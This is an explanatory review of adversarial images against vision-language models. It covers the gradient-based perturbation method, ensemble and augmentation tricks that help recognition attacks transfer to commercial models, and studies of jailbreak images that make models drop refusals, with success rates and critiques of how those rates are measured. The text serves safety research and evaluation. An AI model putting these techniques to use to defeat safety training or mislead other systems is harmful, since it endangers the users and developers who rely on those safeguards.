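# Why adversarial images transfer across vision-language models, and what that means for safety training

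## What are vision-language models, adversarial images and transfer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to describe photographs, read charts and transcribe documents. An adversarial image is one optimised to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend. For example, the model may describe a scene that isn't there, or answer a request it would normally refuse.

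Researchers have studied adversarial images since the early 2010s, at first on image classifiers, which only sort pictures into categories. They soon found that an image made against one network often works on others too, including networks whose internals its maker never had access to. This effect, called transfer, matters because the companies behind the most capable VLMs keep their weights (the numbers a network learns in training) secret, which gives little protection if an attack built on a freely available model also works on theirs. It also matters for safety training, because companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a weakness common to many models could defeat that training in many products at once.

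### One image, from pixels to answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Grounding-Driven Attack*).

Gemma 3, an open model from Google, is one example, and the figures here come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The vision encoder, which has about 417 million parameters, computes one vector per patch, and these vectors are its representation of the image. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors until a 16 × 16 grid remains. The projector, here a single linear layer, converts each of the 256 remaining vectors to the same length as the language model's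 word vectors. The results enter the prompt as 256 "visual tokens" next to the user's question, and the language model generates its answer one token at a time. Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, works similarly. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), its patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

So the language model never receives pixels. In a model built this way, a change to the image can affect the answer only through those few hundred vectors.

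### Which parts models have in common

Vision encoders are expensive to train, so developers often use an existing one. OpenAI's CLIP trained on pairs of images and captions, learning to give each image and its caption similar vectors. Google's SigLIP follows the same idea with a different training objective, and Meta's DINOv2 learned from images alone. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the newer SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion image-text samples.

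The projector is usually new, because it has to connect a particular encoder to a particular language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open VLM whose approach later models followed. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen throughout, so LLaVA's encoder is identical to the one anyone can download.

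Other developers keep training the encoder. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) contrasts Gemma 3, which keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen, with InternVL3, whose developers adapted its encoder by training it jointly with the rest of the model. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the report on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes an encoder with the same architecture as Qwen2.5-VL's, its own linear projector, and further training to suit Korean material. Two products with "the same encoder" may therefore have identical weights, weights that have diverged from the same starting point, or only the same architecture. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder gains most when the weights are identical.

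Some recent models don't use a ready-made image encoder. Brown and colleagues note that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trains its encoder from scratch along with the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no encoder at all. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), one matrix of 35 million parameters maps patches of 48 × 48 pixels straight into the language model, while the larger versions of Gemma 4 use a frozen encoder of 550 million parameters. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, call this encoder-free design early fusion, meaning that raw patches and text go into a single network with almost no parameters reserved for vision. But Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use the same term to mean that images are in the training mix from the first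 step, and their own early-fusion models have a ready-made SigLIP 2 encoder. "Encoder-free" is therefore the clearer name for Gemma 4 12B.

Even there, something like an encoder seems to form. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the early-to-middle layers of Gemma 4 12B behave like an encoder, and that the output depends strongly on activations at the image positions up to layer 22. But the developers did not choose this encoder from existing pretrained ones. Released encoders may also become less common, since Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one when both training recipes used the same total compute. Their test used the same images for both, so a released encoder trained on more data might still do better.

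### Perturbations and their budget

A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial perturbation is a set of changes to those values, and its budget limits how large the changes may be. The most common budget in current work is 16/255, which lets each value change by at most 16, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, which leaves a lot of room to alter the image even though a person still recognises the picture.

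Attackers find the perturbation with the same calculus that developers use for training. In training, an algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would alter the model's error, and then adjusts the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. Suppose the aim is to make a dog look like a bowl of fruit to the encoder. The attacker defines a loss L, for instance the distance between the encoder's vector for the altered dog photo and its vector for a photo of fruit, and repeats this step, often some hundreds of times:

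$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(x+\delta))\big)$$

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, ε the budget and α a small step size. The gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each colour value to raise the loss. The minus sign reverses that direction to lower the loss, and "clip" brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it.

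This method works much better on pixels than on words, because a colour value can shift slightly but a word can only be replaced with another word. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot tuned to avoid toxic output, and succeeded at most 8% of the time. When they used images instead, they could steer the open VLMs they tested.

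### Surrogates and victims

The gradient step needs the model's weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has full access to them and black-box if the attacker has none. In the black-box case, the attacker optimises the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and then tries the finished image on the victim model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) states the strict version of these rules, in which the attacker optimises only on surrogates and sends no queries to the victims during optimisation.

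Zhang and colleagues divide transfer into two steps when the surrogate is a vision encoder alone. The perturbation has to disturb the victim's encoder as well as the surrogate's, and the disturbance then has to carry through the victim's projector and language model and change the answer. They observe that most earlier studies of this kind assumed the victim had the same encoder as the surrogate or a very similar one, which removes most of the difficulty of the first step.

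It therefore matters how closely surrogates and victims are related. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a typical recent study, uses DINOv2, the smallest InternVL3 and three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Its twelve victims include closed models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but also two larger InternVL3 models. Success on those two is weaker evidence that attacks transfer between unrelated models.

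### Recognition attacks and jailbreak images

A recognition attack makes a model report something that people do not see in the image. For example, it could make a model describe a photo of a dog on a beach as a bowl of fruit. The description is wrong, but it does not break any of the developer's rules for the model.

A jailbreak image makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model might refuse to write an insulting limerick about a user's colleague, but write it when the user attaches a jailbreak image to the same request. The image doesn't have to show anything related to the request, and may look like coloured static.

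The two attacks usually come with different constraints. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who attacks a model directly and has no need for stealth, from a malicious third party, who plants material that an honest user's system will process. Someone who uploads their own jailbreak image is a malicious user. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) therefore set no limit on how much they could change an image, and could freely choose its nearly 800,000 colour values. Most studies of recognition attacks do limit the changes, because the picture must still look like the original.

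Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguish universality from transfer. A universal attack works for many inputs or requests, and an attack transfers if it works on models that weren't used to optimise it. They optimised each image against a collection of requests on frozen models, then tested universality on held-back requests and transfer on held-back models. An image can work for every held-back request and still fail on the held-back models.

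### What safety fine-tuning trains

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text from the internet. With pretraining alone, the model follows instructions poorly and reproduces the toxicity of its sources. Carlini and colleagues describe the two usual remedies. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Safety fine-tuning uses such methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

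Safety training changes the probability of a refusal, but the model can keep the ability to produce the harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) suggests this with an experiment on Llama 2, an older safety-tuned language model from Meta. The researchers gave the model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without any attack. An AI judge counted 25 of the 50 as successes. The paper calls this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

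For VLMs, it also matters which part received the safety training. Of the eleven open VLMs and VLM families that Schaeffer and colleagues tabulated in 2024, none had been safety-trained as a complete VLM, though some contained a language model that had been safety-trained before assembly. Assembly can undo that training, because further training weakens refusals even when the data is harmless. A jailbreak image that works on such a model may therefore have overcome little safety training. More recently, developers have done more. Google DeepMind reports filtering Gemma 4's data and taking measures during training to align the models with its safety policies, but gives little detail on how.

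### Why success rates do not compare across studies

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's criterion for success, but these criteria vary widely. For recognition attacks, Zhang and colleagues' definition of transfer accepts any incorrect answer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests for a specific false scene and counts a success when the victim's caption scores at least 0.3 for similarity with a caption of the target image. It also reports three separate rates for how often the caption mentions at least one, at least two or all three of a set of keywords. For jailbreak images, Carlini and colleagues looked for a chosen toxic word anywhere in the output, while Schaeffer and colleagues required answers that were both harmful and useful to the person asking.

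The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that applies the criterion. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight text attacks on three language models and scored the results in several ways. Attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time under an AI judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which covers attacks spread over several turns of conversation, also reports lower success rates when three judges have to agree, with the largest drops for attacks whose original judges were the most lenient.

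An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack with a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that comparing rates based on different numbers of tries is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately. Differences within one study, with one judge and equal numbers of tries, are much safer to interpret.

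Reported attack success rates often lack a baseline, meaning how often the model complies without an attack. By the refusal-phrase count, Vicuna was counted as complying with 30% of Nguyen and colleagues' requests without any attack, and Llama 2 with none. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this objection to a 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues, which reported jailbreak images that transfer but gave no baseline. Its rate of about 25% for LLaVA was roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from their own models without an attack, where random variation between answers moved the figures by about ten points either way. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of Niu and colleagues' showcase examples without the image, the answer was almost the same.

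## Do images that change what a model sees carry over to other models?

Recognition attacks carry over even to commercial models whose weights the attacker has never had. In 2026 tests, the best attacks made these models describe a particular wrong scene in about 60 to 75% of attempts on average. The success rate varies widely between models and depends on how closely the description has to match the scene the attacker chose.

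An attack is targeted when the attacker chooses the scene in advance. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong answer from the model counts as a success. Most recent work on closed models studies targeted attacks.

### Moving one image's embedding towards another's

The attacker starts with two pictures, such as a source image x of a dog and a target image t of a bowl of fruit, and tries to make vision encoders represent x much as they represent t. Besides its patch vectors, an encoder such as CLIP outputs an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole image, and most attacks start from this vector. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, give a basic objective for N encoders, which amounts to:

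$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L(\delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_n(x+\delta),\, f_n(t)\big)$$

Here fₙ is the nth encoder. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so L falls as the altered source's vector turns towards the target's, on average across the N encoders. The attacker lowers L with the gradient steps described earlier, usually about 300 of them, within the common budget of 16/255. The formula doesn't include the victim's encoder, which may differ from all N surrogates, and the attack works only if the altered image also moves towards the target in that encoder.

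Using several encoders at once makes that more likely. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component that other models share and a component specific to that surrogate. If the nth gradient is s + rₙ, where s is the shared part, the gradient of the average loss is:

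$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s+r_n) \;=\; s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n$$

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. If the specific parts are similar in size and unrelated to one another, averaging them across N encoders shrinks them by a factor of √N, to about 58% of their original size with three encoders and 45% with five. Three versions of CLIP probably share some peculiarities, so less cancels out in practice.

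Even so, the measured effect is large. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, Yuan and colleagues' method, FRA-Attack, succeeded in 60% of attempts on average across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With only one of the three encoders, it succeeded in 6%, 23% and 14% of attempts on those models, respectively. An older method, M-Attack, succeeded in only 1 or 2% of attempts with the same single encoder.

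### How the attacks improved

The first attacks of this kind on VLMs date from 2023. According to Yuan and colleagues, AttackVLM first showed that aligning one image with another in public encoders such as CLIP could also mislead LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another early open VLM. Another team attacked Google's chatbot Bard in the same year. Neither attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on any of the six current closed models that Yuan and colleagues tested.

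M-Attack, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, changed this by randomly cropping and resizing the images before each comparison, so the perturbation has to carry details of the target at several scales. FOA-Attack, from later that year, also groups the patch vectors of each image and matches the groups, because a single embedding leaves out much of the detail. Most later methods keep the ensemble of surrogates and change what they compare or how they compute the gradient. Six of the eight attacks from 2025 and 2026 that Wang and colleagues compare use an ensemble.

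FRA-Attack, from May 2026, filters the gradient to weaken fine-grained patterns, which Yuan and colleagues consider mostly specific to the surrogate, and keep smoother ones. IAU-FOA, a 2026 extension of FOA-Attack, varies the altered image's brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the perturbation can't depend on one exact rendering. In a test on 100 image pairs, IAU-FOA's success rate on six commercial models was 85.5%. It fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, and to 69.2% without the matching of patch groups. Gradient filtering and the brightness and colour changes both seem to work by preventing the perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely.

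### Success rates on commercial models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which introduces IAU-FOA, reports the most recent large test. The researchers paired 1,000 source images with 1,000 target images and optimised each perturbation on the five surrogates listed earlier. They asked every victim model to describe the altered image in at most 25 words, and also to describe the target image. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success, meaning that the descriptions had the same subject but could differ in perspective or detail.

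IAU-FOA succeeded in 75.0% of attempts on average across six commercial models, ranging from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. Across six open models, it averaged 86.3%.

Accidental matches explain very little of this. Two weaker attacks, COA and AnyAttack, scored 0.1% and 0.6% on the same pairs and commercial models, so descriptions of unrelated pictures almost never reach 0.5 by chance. The researchers also checked whether the attack worked mainly on pairs that were already alike, but successful pairs were only slightly more similar than failed ones, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 against 0.466.

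In August 2026 the researchers repeated the test on five newer commercial models, with an average success rate of 66.7%. The rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and was 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. This test is cleaner than the first, because the researchers had chosen some of IAU-FOA's settings by comparing results on the first six models. The lower average is weak evidence that newer models resist much better, because three of the five come from OpenAI, whose models were already the hardest to fool. If each company counted equally, the newer average would be about 72%. The average success rate on OpenAI's models did fall, from about 68% to 59%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

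M-Attack averaged 34.8% on the first six models in the same test, far below the rate of over 90% that Li and colleagues claimed against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the title of their 2025 paper. Both the models and the protocol have changed since then. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 91.2% for M-Attack on GPT-4o, counting any similarity above 0.3 as a success. On GPT-5.4, Yuan and colleagues measured 55.4% with the same threshold and 23.4% with a threshold of 0.5. The newer model and the stricter threshold each seem to account for about half of the drop from 91.2% to 23.4%, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different image pairs.

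The numbers replicate well when the protocols are similar. FRA-Attack and IAU-FOA share no authors but report similar figures for M-Attack: 23.4% and 21.9% on GPT-5.4, and 42.1% and 42.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. FRA-Attack used three CLIP surrogates, and IAU-FOA added DINOv2 and a small InternVL3. For M-Attack, then, going from one encoder to three seems to matter far more than going from three to five.

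### How close the description has to be

Yuan and colleagues scored the same attacks at four thresholds, and the results varied more with the threshold than with the attack.

| Similarity threshold | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | FRA-Attack on GPT-5.4 | M-Attack on Claude Opus 4.6 | FRA-Attack on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.4% | 75.4% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 44.5% | 49.2% | 76.8% |
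| 0.7 | 10.4% | 26.8% | 29.1% | 58.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 12.1% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the two descriptions need only share a general theme. At 0.9, they have to be nearly identical in meaning, and almost every attempt fails. The 0.9 threshold probably understates how well the attack works, because two fair descriptions of the same photograph could also score below it if one mentions a detail the other leaves out. The 0.7 threshold may be the most informative, since it requires the same subject and core meaning. At that threshold, FRA-Attack fully redirects Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time and GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time.

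A keyword check gives a similar result. GPT-4o chose up to three nouns from each target description, and Yuan and colleagues looked for them in each model's description of the altered image. GPT-5.4 mentioned at least one of the nouns in 73% of cases but all of them in only 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 92% and 28%. The attack often makes a model describe the target's main object but not the rest of the scene.

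The threshold's effect also depends on the model being attacked. On Gemma 3 27B, four weak attacks passed the 0.3 threshold in 54 to 68% of cases, but in no more than 11% on any other model. Something about Gemma 3's descriptions, or how the judge scores them, lets unrelated pictures pass. FRA-Attack's 77.3% on Gemma 3 at that threshold is therefore mostly this background rate. At 0.5, the weak attacks passed in 9 to 16% of cases and FRA-Attack in 28.0%, which makes Gemma 3 the hardest of the fifteen models to fool.

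Turning on reasoning did not protect the attacked models. FRA-Attack's success rate at the 0.5 threshold went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. These changes could be noise, since repeated runs vary by two or three points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts perception before any reasoning starts, which is plausible because the language model never receives the pixels. But the models only had to describe the image. A model might notice a problem if it had something to compare the image with, such as a caption or a second photograph of the same place.

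### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every source image. A perturbation made for one photograph usually fails on another. Lu and colleagues took perturbations that FOA-Attack had optimised on some images and added them to different ones. The success rate on GPT-4o was 93.0% on the original images and 3.3% on the new ones, even with the lenient threshold of 0.3.

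A method from January 2026 looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that is meant to make a model see a chosen target image in any photograph it is added to. For each of 100 target images, the researchers optimised one perturbation on 20 source images and tested it on 30 others. It succeeded on those 30 in 61.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude 4.5. An attacker could therefore compute the perturbation once and add it to new photographs with almost no extra work.

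The number of source images matters in the same way as the number of surrogates. On GPT-4o, a perturbation made with two source images worked on 95.0% of the images used to make it but only 9.0% of unseen ones. With twenty, the figures were 85.5% and 61.7%. The extra images prevent the perturbation from relying on details of particular photographs, but they also make it less effective on the originals.

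The results are less precise than those for single images. GPT-4o's descriptions of unseen images contained all three of the target's keywords only 9.9% of the time. Still, any picture can be used as the target. Lu and colleagues contrast this with X-Transfer, a 2025 universal attack on CLIP models whose targets were limited to ten fixed text descriptions.

### Where transfer weakens

Transfer depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Yuan and colleagues tested four limits on 100 image pairs and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 4.0% with a limit of 4/255, 28.3% with 8/255, 60.0% with 16/255 and 80.0% with 32/255. Success rises steeply around the usual limit of 16/255, so results obtained with that limit don't carry over to attacks that need to be subtler.

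Transfer also depends on the target model, and a newer model can be more vulnerable. In Lu and colleagues' tests, M-Attack had a success rate of 14.5% against Claude 4.5 at the 0.3 threshold. Yuan and colleagues used the same attack and threshold against the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and measured 80.5%. The two studies used different image pairs, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Anthropic may have switched to a vision encoder that behaves more like CLIP, but outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish the design.

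Differences between encoders are the most obvious obstacle to transfer. Zhang and colleagues studied them by ranking the patches of each image by their importance to a model and comparing the top fifth between models. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap with two versions of CLIP was 0.156 and 0.095 for SigLIP, and 0.112 and 0.109 for LLaVA. Two random sets would overlap by about 0.11, because they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. The regions that mattered to each model therefore overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

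Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack concentrated on the regions the surrogate relies on most will often miss those the victim uses. They propose attacking the regions that match the image's caption instead. They located these regions with CLIP and a written caption, and found that they overlapped somewhat more with those LLaVA used, at 0.223. They then used this idea in an untargeted attack with an average budget of 8/255 and CLIP-L, a large version of CLIP, as the only surrogate. The attack succeeded 39.0% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3, compared with 31.4% and 31.6% for the best earlier attack in their test.

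The gain only partly supports their explanation, since the new attack also changed the loss. LLaVA also fits the explanation poorly. Its encoder is a version of CLIP-L, yet the regions LLaVA relied on overlapped with CLIP-L's no more than expected by chance. If overlap decided transfer, LLaVA should have been as hard to fool as the others, but it was the easiest of the three, at 55.4%. Having a related encoder seems to matter more than attending to the same regions.

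In the same study, the success of one of the older attacks depended heavily on the target model's encoder. The attack, also made on CLIP-L, succeeded in 97.0% of cases on OpenFlamingo, an older open model with the same encoder. It succeeded in 41.8% of cases on LLaVA and about 24% on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, whose encoders are not CLIP. The gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA suggests that the rest of the model matters too, including the projector, the language model and the resolution of the image input.

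These figures come from a single surrogate. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial models with images optimised on three versions of CLIP, varying the input during optimisation. Their untargeted attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues' targeted attack averaged 28.3% at a similar budget, on a different set of models. Making an unfamiliar model misdescribe a picture is much easier than making it describe a specific different picture.

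## Do images that make a model drop its refusals carry over?

Jailbreak images transfer far less reliably than recognition attacks. In the largest study, an image that jailbroke one open model almost never worked on another unless the two were nearly identical. Some attacks from 2026 transfer between open models from different developers. The evidence on large commercial models is mixed and hard to interpret, because models answer some harmful requests without any attack.

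### More than 40 models, almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know which similarities between two models let a jailbreak image transfer, so they needed many VLMs that differed in one part at a time. They gathered more than 40, taking most from Prismatic, a suite of open VLMs that combines various encoders with various language models, and building 18 more around newer language models. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2.

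The researchers optimised each image to make harmful answers to a set of requests more likely. Claude 3 Opus rated the models' answers to requests that weren't used to make the images, from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful), and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. The percentages they report are therefore average ratings, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

All 30 models, attacked one at a time, dropped their refusals in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not their language models had safety training. None of the resulting images worked on any other model. This held even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model, and regardless of the starting picture or the set of requests used in the optimisation.

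Using several surrogate models had made recognition attacks transfer much better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same approach with three ensembles of eight VLMs each. Every image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, so the failure to transfer was not due to too little optimisation.

The researchers do not rule out transferable jailbreak images. They used one fairly simple optimisation method and say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones.

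### Near-copies are the exception

Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between ordinary pairs of models, so they looked for it between models that were almost the same. Four of their VLMs started with the same CLIP encoder, language model and randomly initialised projector, and differed only in how much extra data they trained on. An image made to attack the model trained on the least extra data raised the average score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model reached 87.5%.

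Training a VLM further, even on the same data, weakens an attack. The researchers made an image for a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that VLM. The image worked best on the versions after 1.25 and 1.5 passes. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above that version's score of about 30% without an attack.

One small difference in training stopped transfer completely. Some developers, including LLaVA's, train a VLM in two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together. Others train both together from the start. An image made for a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model built from identical parts. The language model doesn't change during the first stage, so the two models differ mainly in the projector they had when joint training began. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer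 depends critically on how the encoder's output enters the language model. This inference rests on a single pair of models, but it would also explain why a shared encoder doesn't help, since each projector converts the same image vectors differently.

The attack does work with enough near-copies. For each of these nine closely related VLMs, the researchers optimised an image on the other eight. The image scored close to the maximum on the ninth, and clearly higher than an image optimised on only one or two relatives. The two-stage model was again the exception, and resisted even the image optimised on the other eight. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open model is more exposed, because at least one close relative of its product is public.

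### Models that read images as tokens

If the projector blocks transfer, jailbreak images might carry over better between models without one. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked one such model, Meta's Chameleon. It converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them in the same network as words.

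The best image made on the 7-billion-parameter version drew harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 unseen requests, up from 2.5% without an attack. On the 30-billion-parameter version, the rate was 0%. On LLaVA-1.6, the rate was 10.0% with the image and 8.8% without, a difference of one request.

Part of this failure comes from how the images were made rather than from differences between the models. Chameleon rounds each piece of an image to the nearest token, and gradients can't pass through the rounding. Rando and colleagues therefore optimised their images using two variants of a smooth approximation. Images from the more successful variant failed even on the 7-billion-parameter model once the normal rounding was restored. Images from the other variant still worked there for 47.5% of requests, so they are the fairer test of transfer. They did no better on the other two models, where they worked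 for 0% and 10.0% of requests.

The larger Chameleon is also a hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack. Text attacks can transfer where images don't, but not reliably. LLaVA-1.6, which is less strict, complied with 8.8% of the requests without an attack and 41.3% when the researchers added a text string they had optimised on the small Chameleon. With a second string, optimised on more requests, it complied with only 7.5%.

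### Why a success rate needs a baseline

Studies disagree on whether jailbreak images transfer. The 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues reported success on four open VLMs but gave no baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense. They also accepted answers that rephrased the request or partly described a harmful picture, and they started their optimisation from harmful pictures, such as one of a grenade. A model that only described what it saw could therefore add to the success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested whether the jailbreak image drew more harmful and useful answers than an ordinary image did.

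Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, show that an attack's success rate can be misleading without a baseline. They tested two older attacks on five open VLMs that weren't used to optimise the attacks, with harmful requests from the public SafeBench set. The models complied with 40.6% of the requests without an attack, and with an average of 41.5% under the first attack, VAJM. The second attack, UMK, succeeded 97.8% of the time on its surrogate but 20.0% of the time on the five other models, about half the rate without an attack.

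Compliance without an attack also varies widely between models and sets of requests. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80.3% of the requests in SafeBench and 21.4% of those in AdvBench, which are more blatantly harmful. Qwen2.5-VL complied with 14.3% and 0.0%, respectively.

This makes it hard to interpret the results for FORCE, an attack that Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) designed to transfer better. They compare it with a standard attack on several open VLMs. Across three of these models and three sets of requests, FORCE raised the success rate by between 0.5 and 11 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.6 with AdvBench, for example, the rate rose from 35.2% to 43.8%. The comparison doesn't show how much either attack improves on using no attack. The average query counts they report suggest that each attack had up to about 100 tries per request. Since Cui and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6 answers about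 a fifth of AdvBench requests without an attack, repeated tries could account for much of the 35.2%.

### One image that worked on several models

Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, did transfer. They optimised one image on one surrogate, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, so that it would still work when shifted, rotated or resized. They also optimised it to draw answers that matched a harmful answer closely in meaning, rather than word for word. They used the same image with every request. The first three rows of the table are averages over the five other open VLMs. MM-SafetyBench is a set of requests written for VLMs.

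| Test | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The increase on open models is large on all three sets of requests. On the three small commercial models, the average success rate rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only about 50 requests, so the attack added between five and seven successes on each. The researchers left the most harmful requests out of these tests, which helps explain why even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered at least a quarter of the requests without an attack.

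The attack had no measurable effect on those two larger models. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate being far smaller than either model. In a separate test on open models, transfer improved with a larger surrogate and fell with a larger victim. But large commercial models also differ from the surrogate in their encoders, projectors and safety training, so size may not be the main reason.

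UltraBreak changes the wording of the request as well as adding an image, and the wording alone could weaken a refusal. To separate the two effects, the researchers also sent the reworded requests without the image. These are the success rates on AdvBench, for four models other than the surrogate:

| Model | Original request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
|---|---|---|---|
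| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the new wording caused nearly all of the increase, so we can learn very little about images from its 92.9%. On the other three models, most of the increase came only with the image. Averaged over all four models, the wording accounts for about two fifths of the increase, and nearly all of that share comes from LLaVA-1.6. On SafeBench, rewording left the average unchanged at about 41%, and adding the image raised it to 71.8%.

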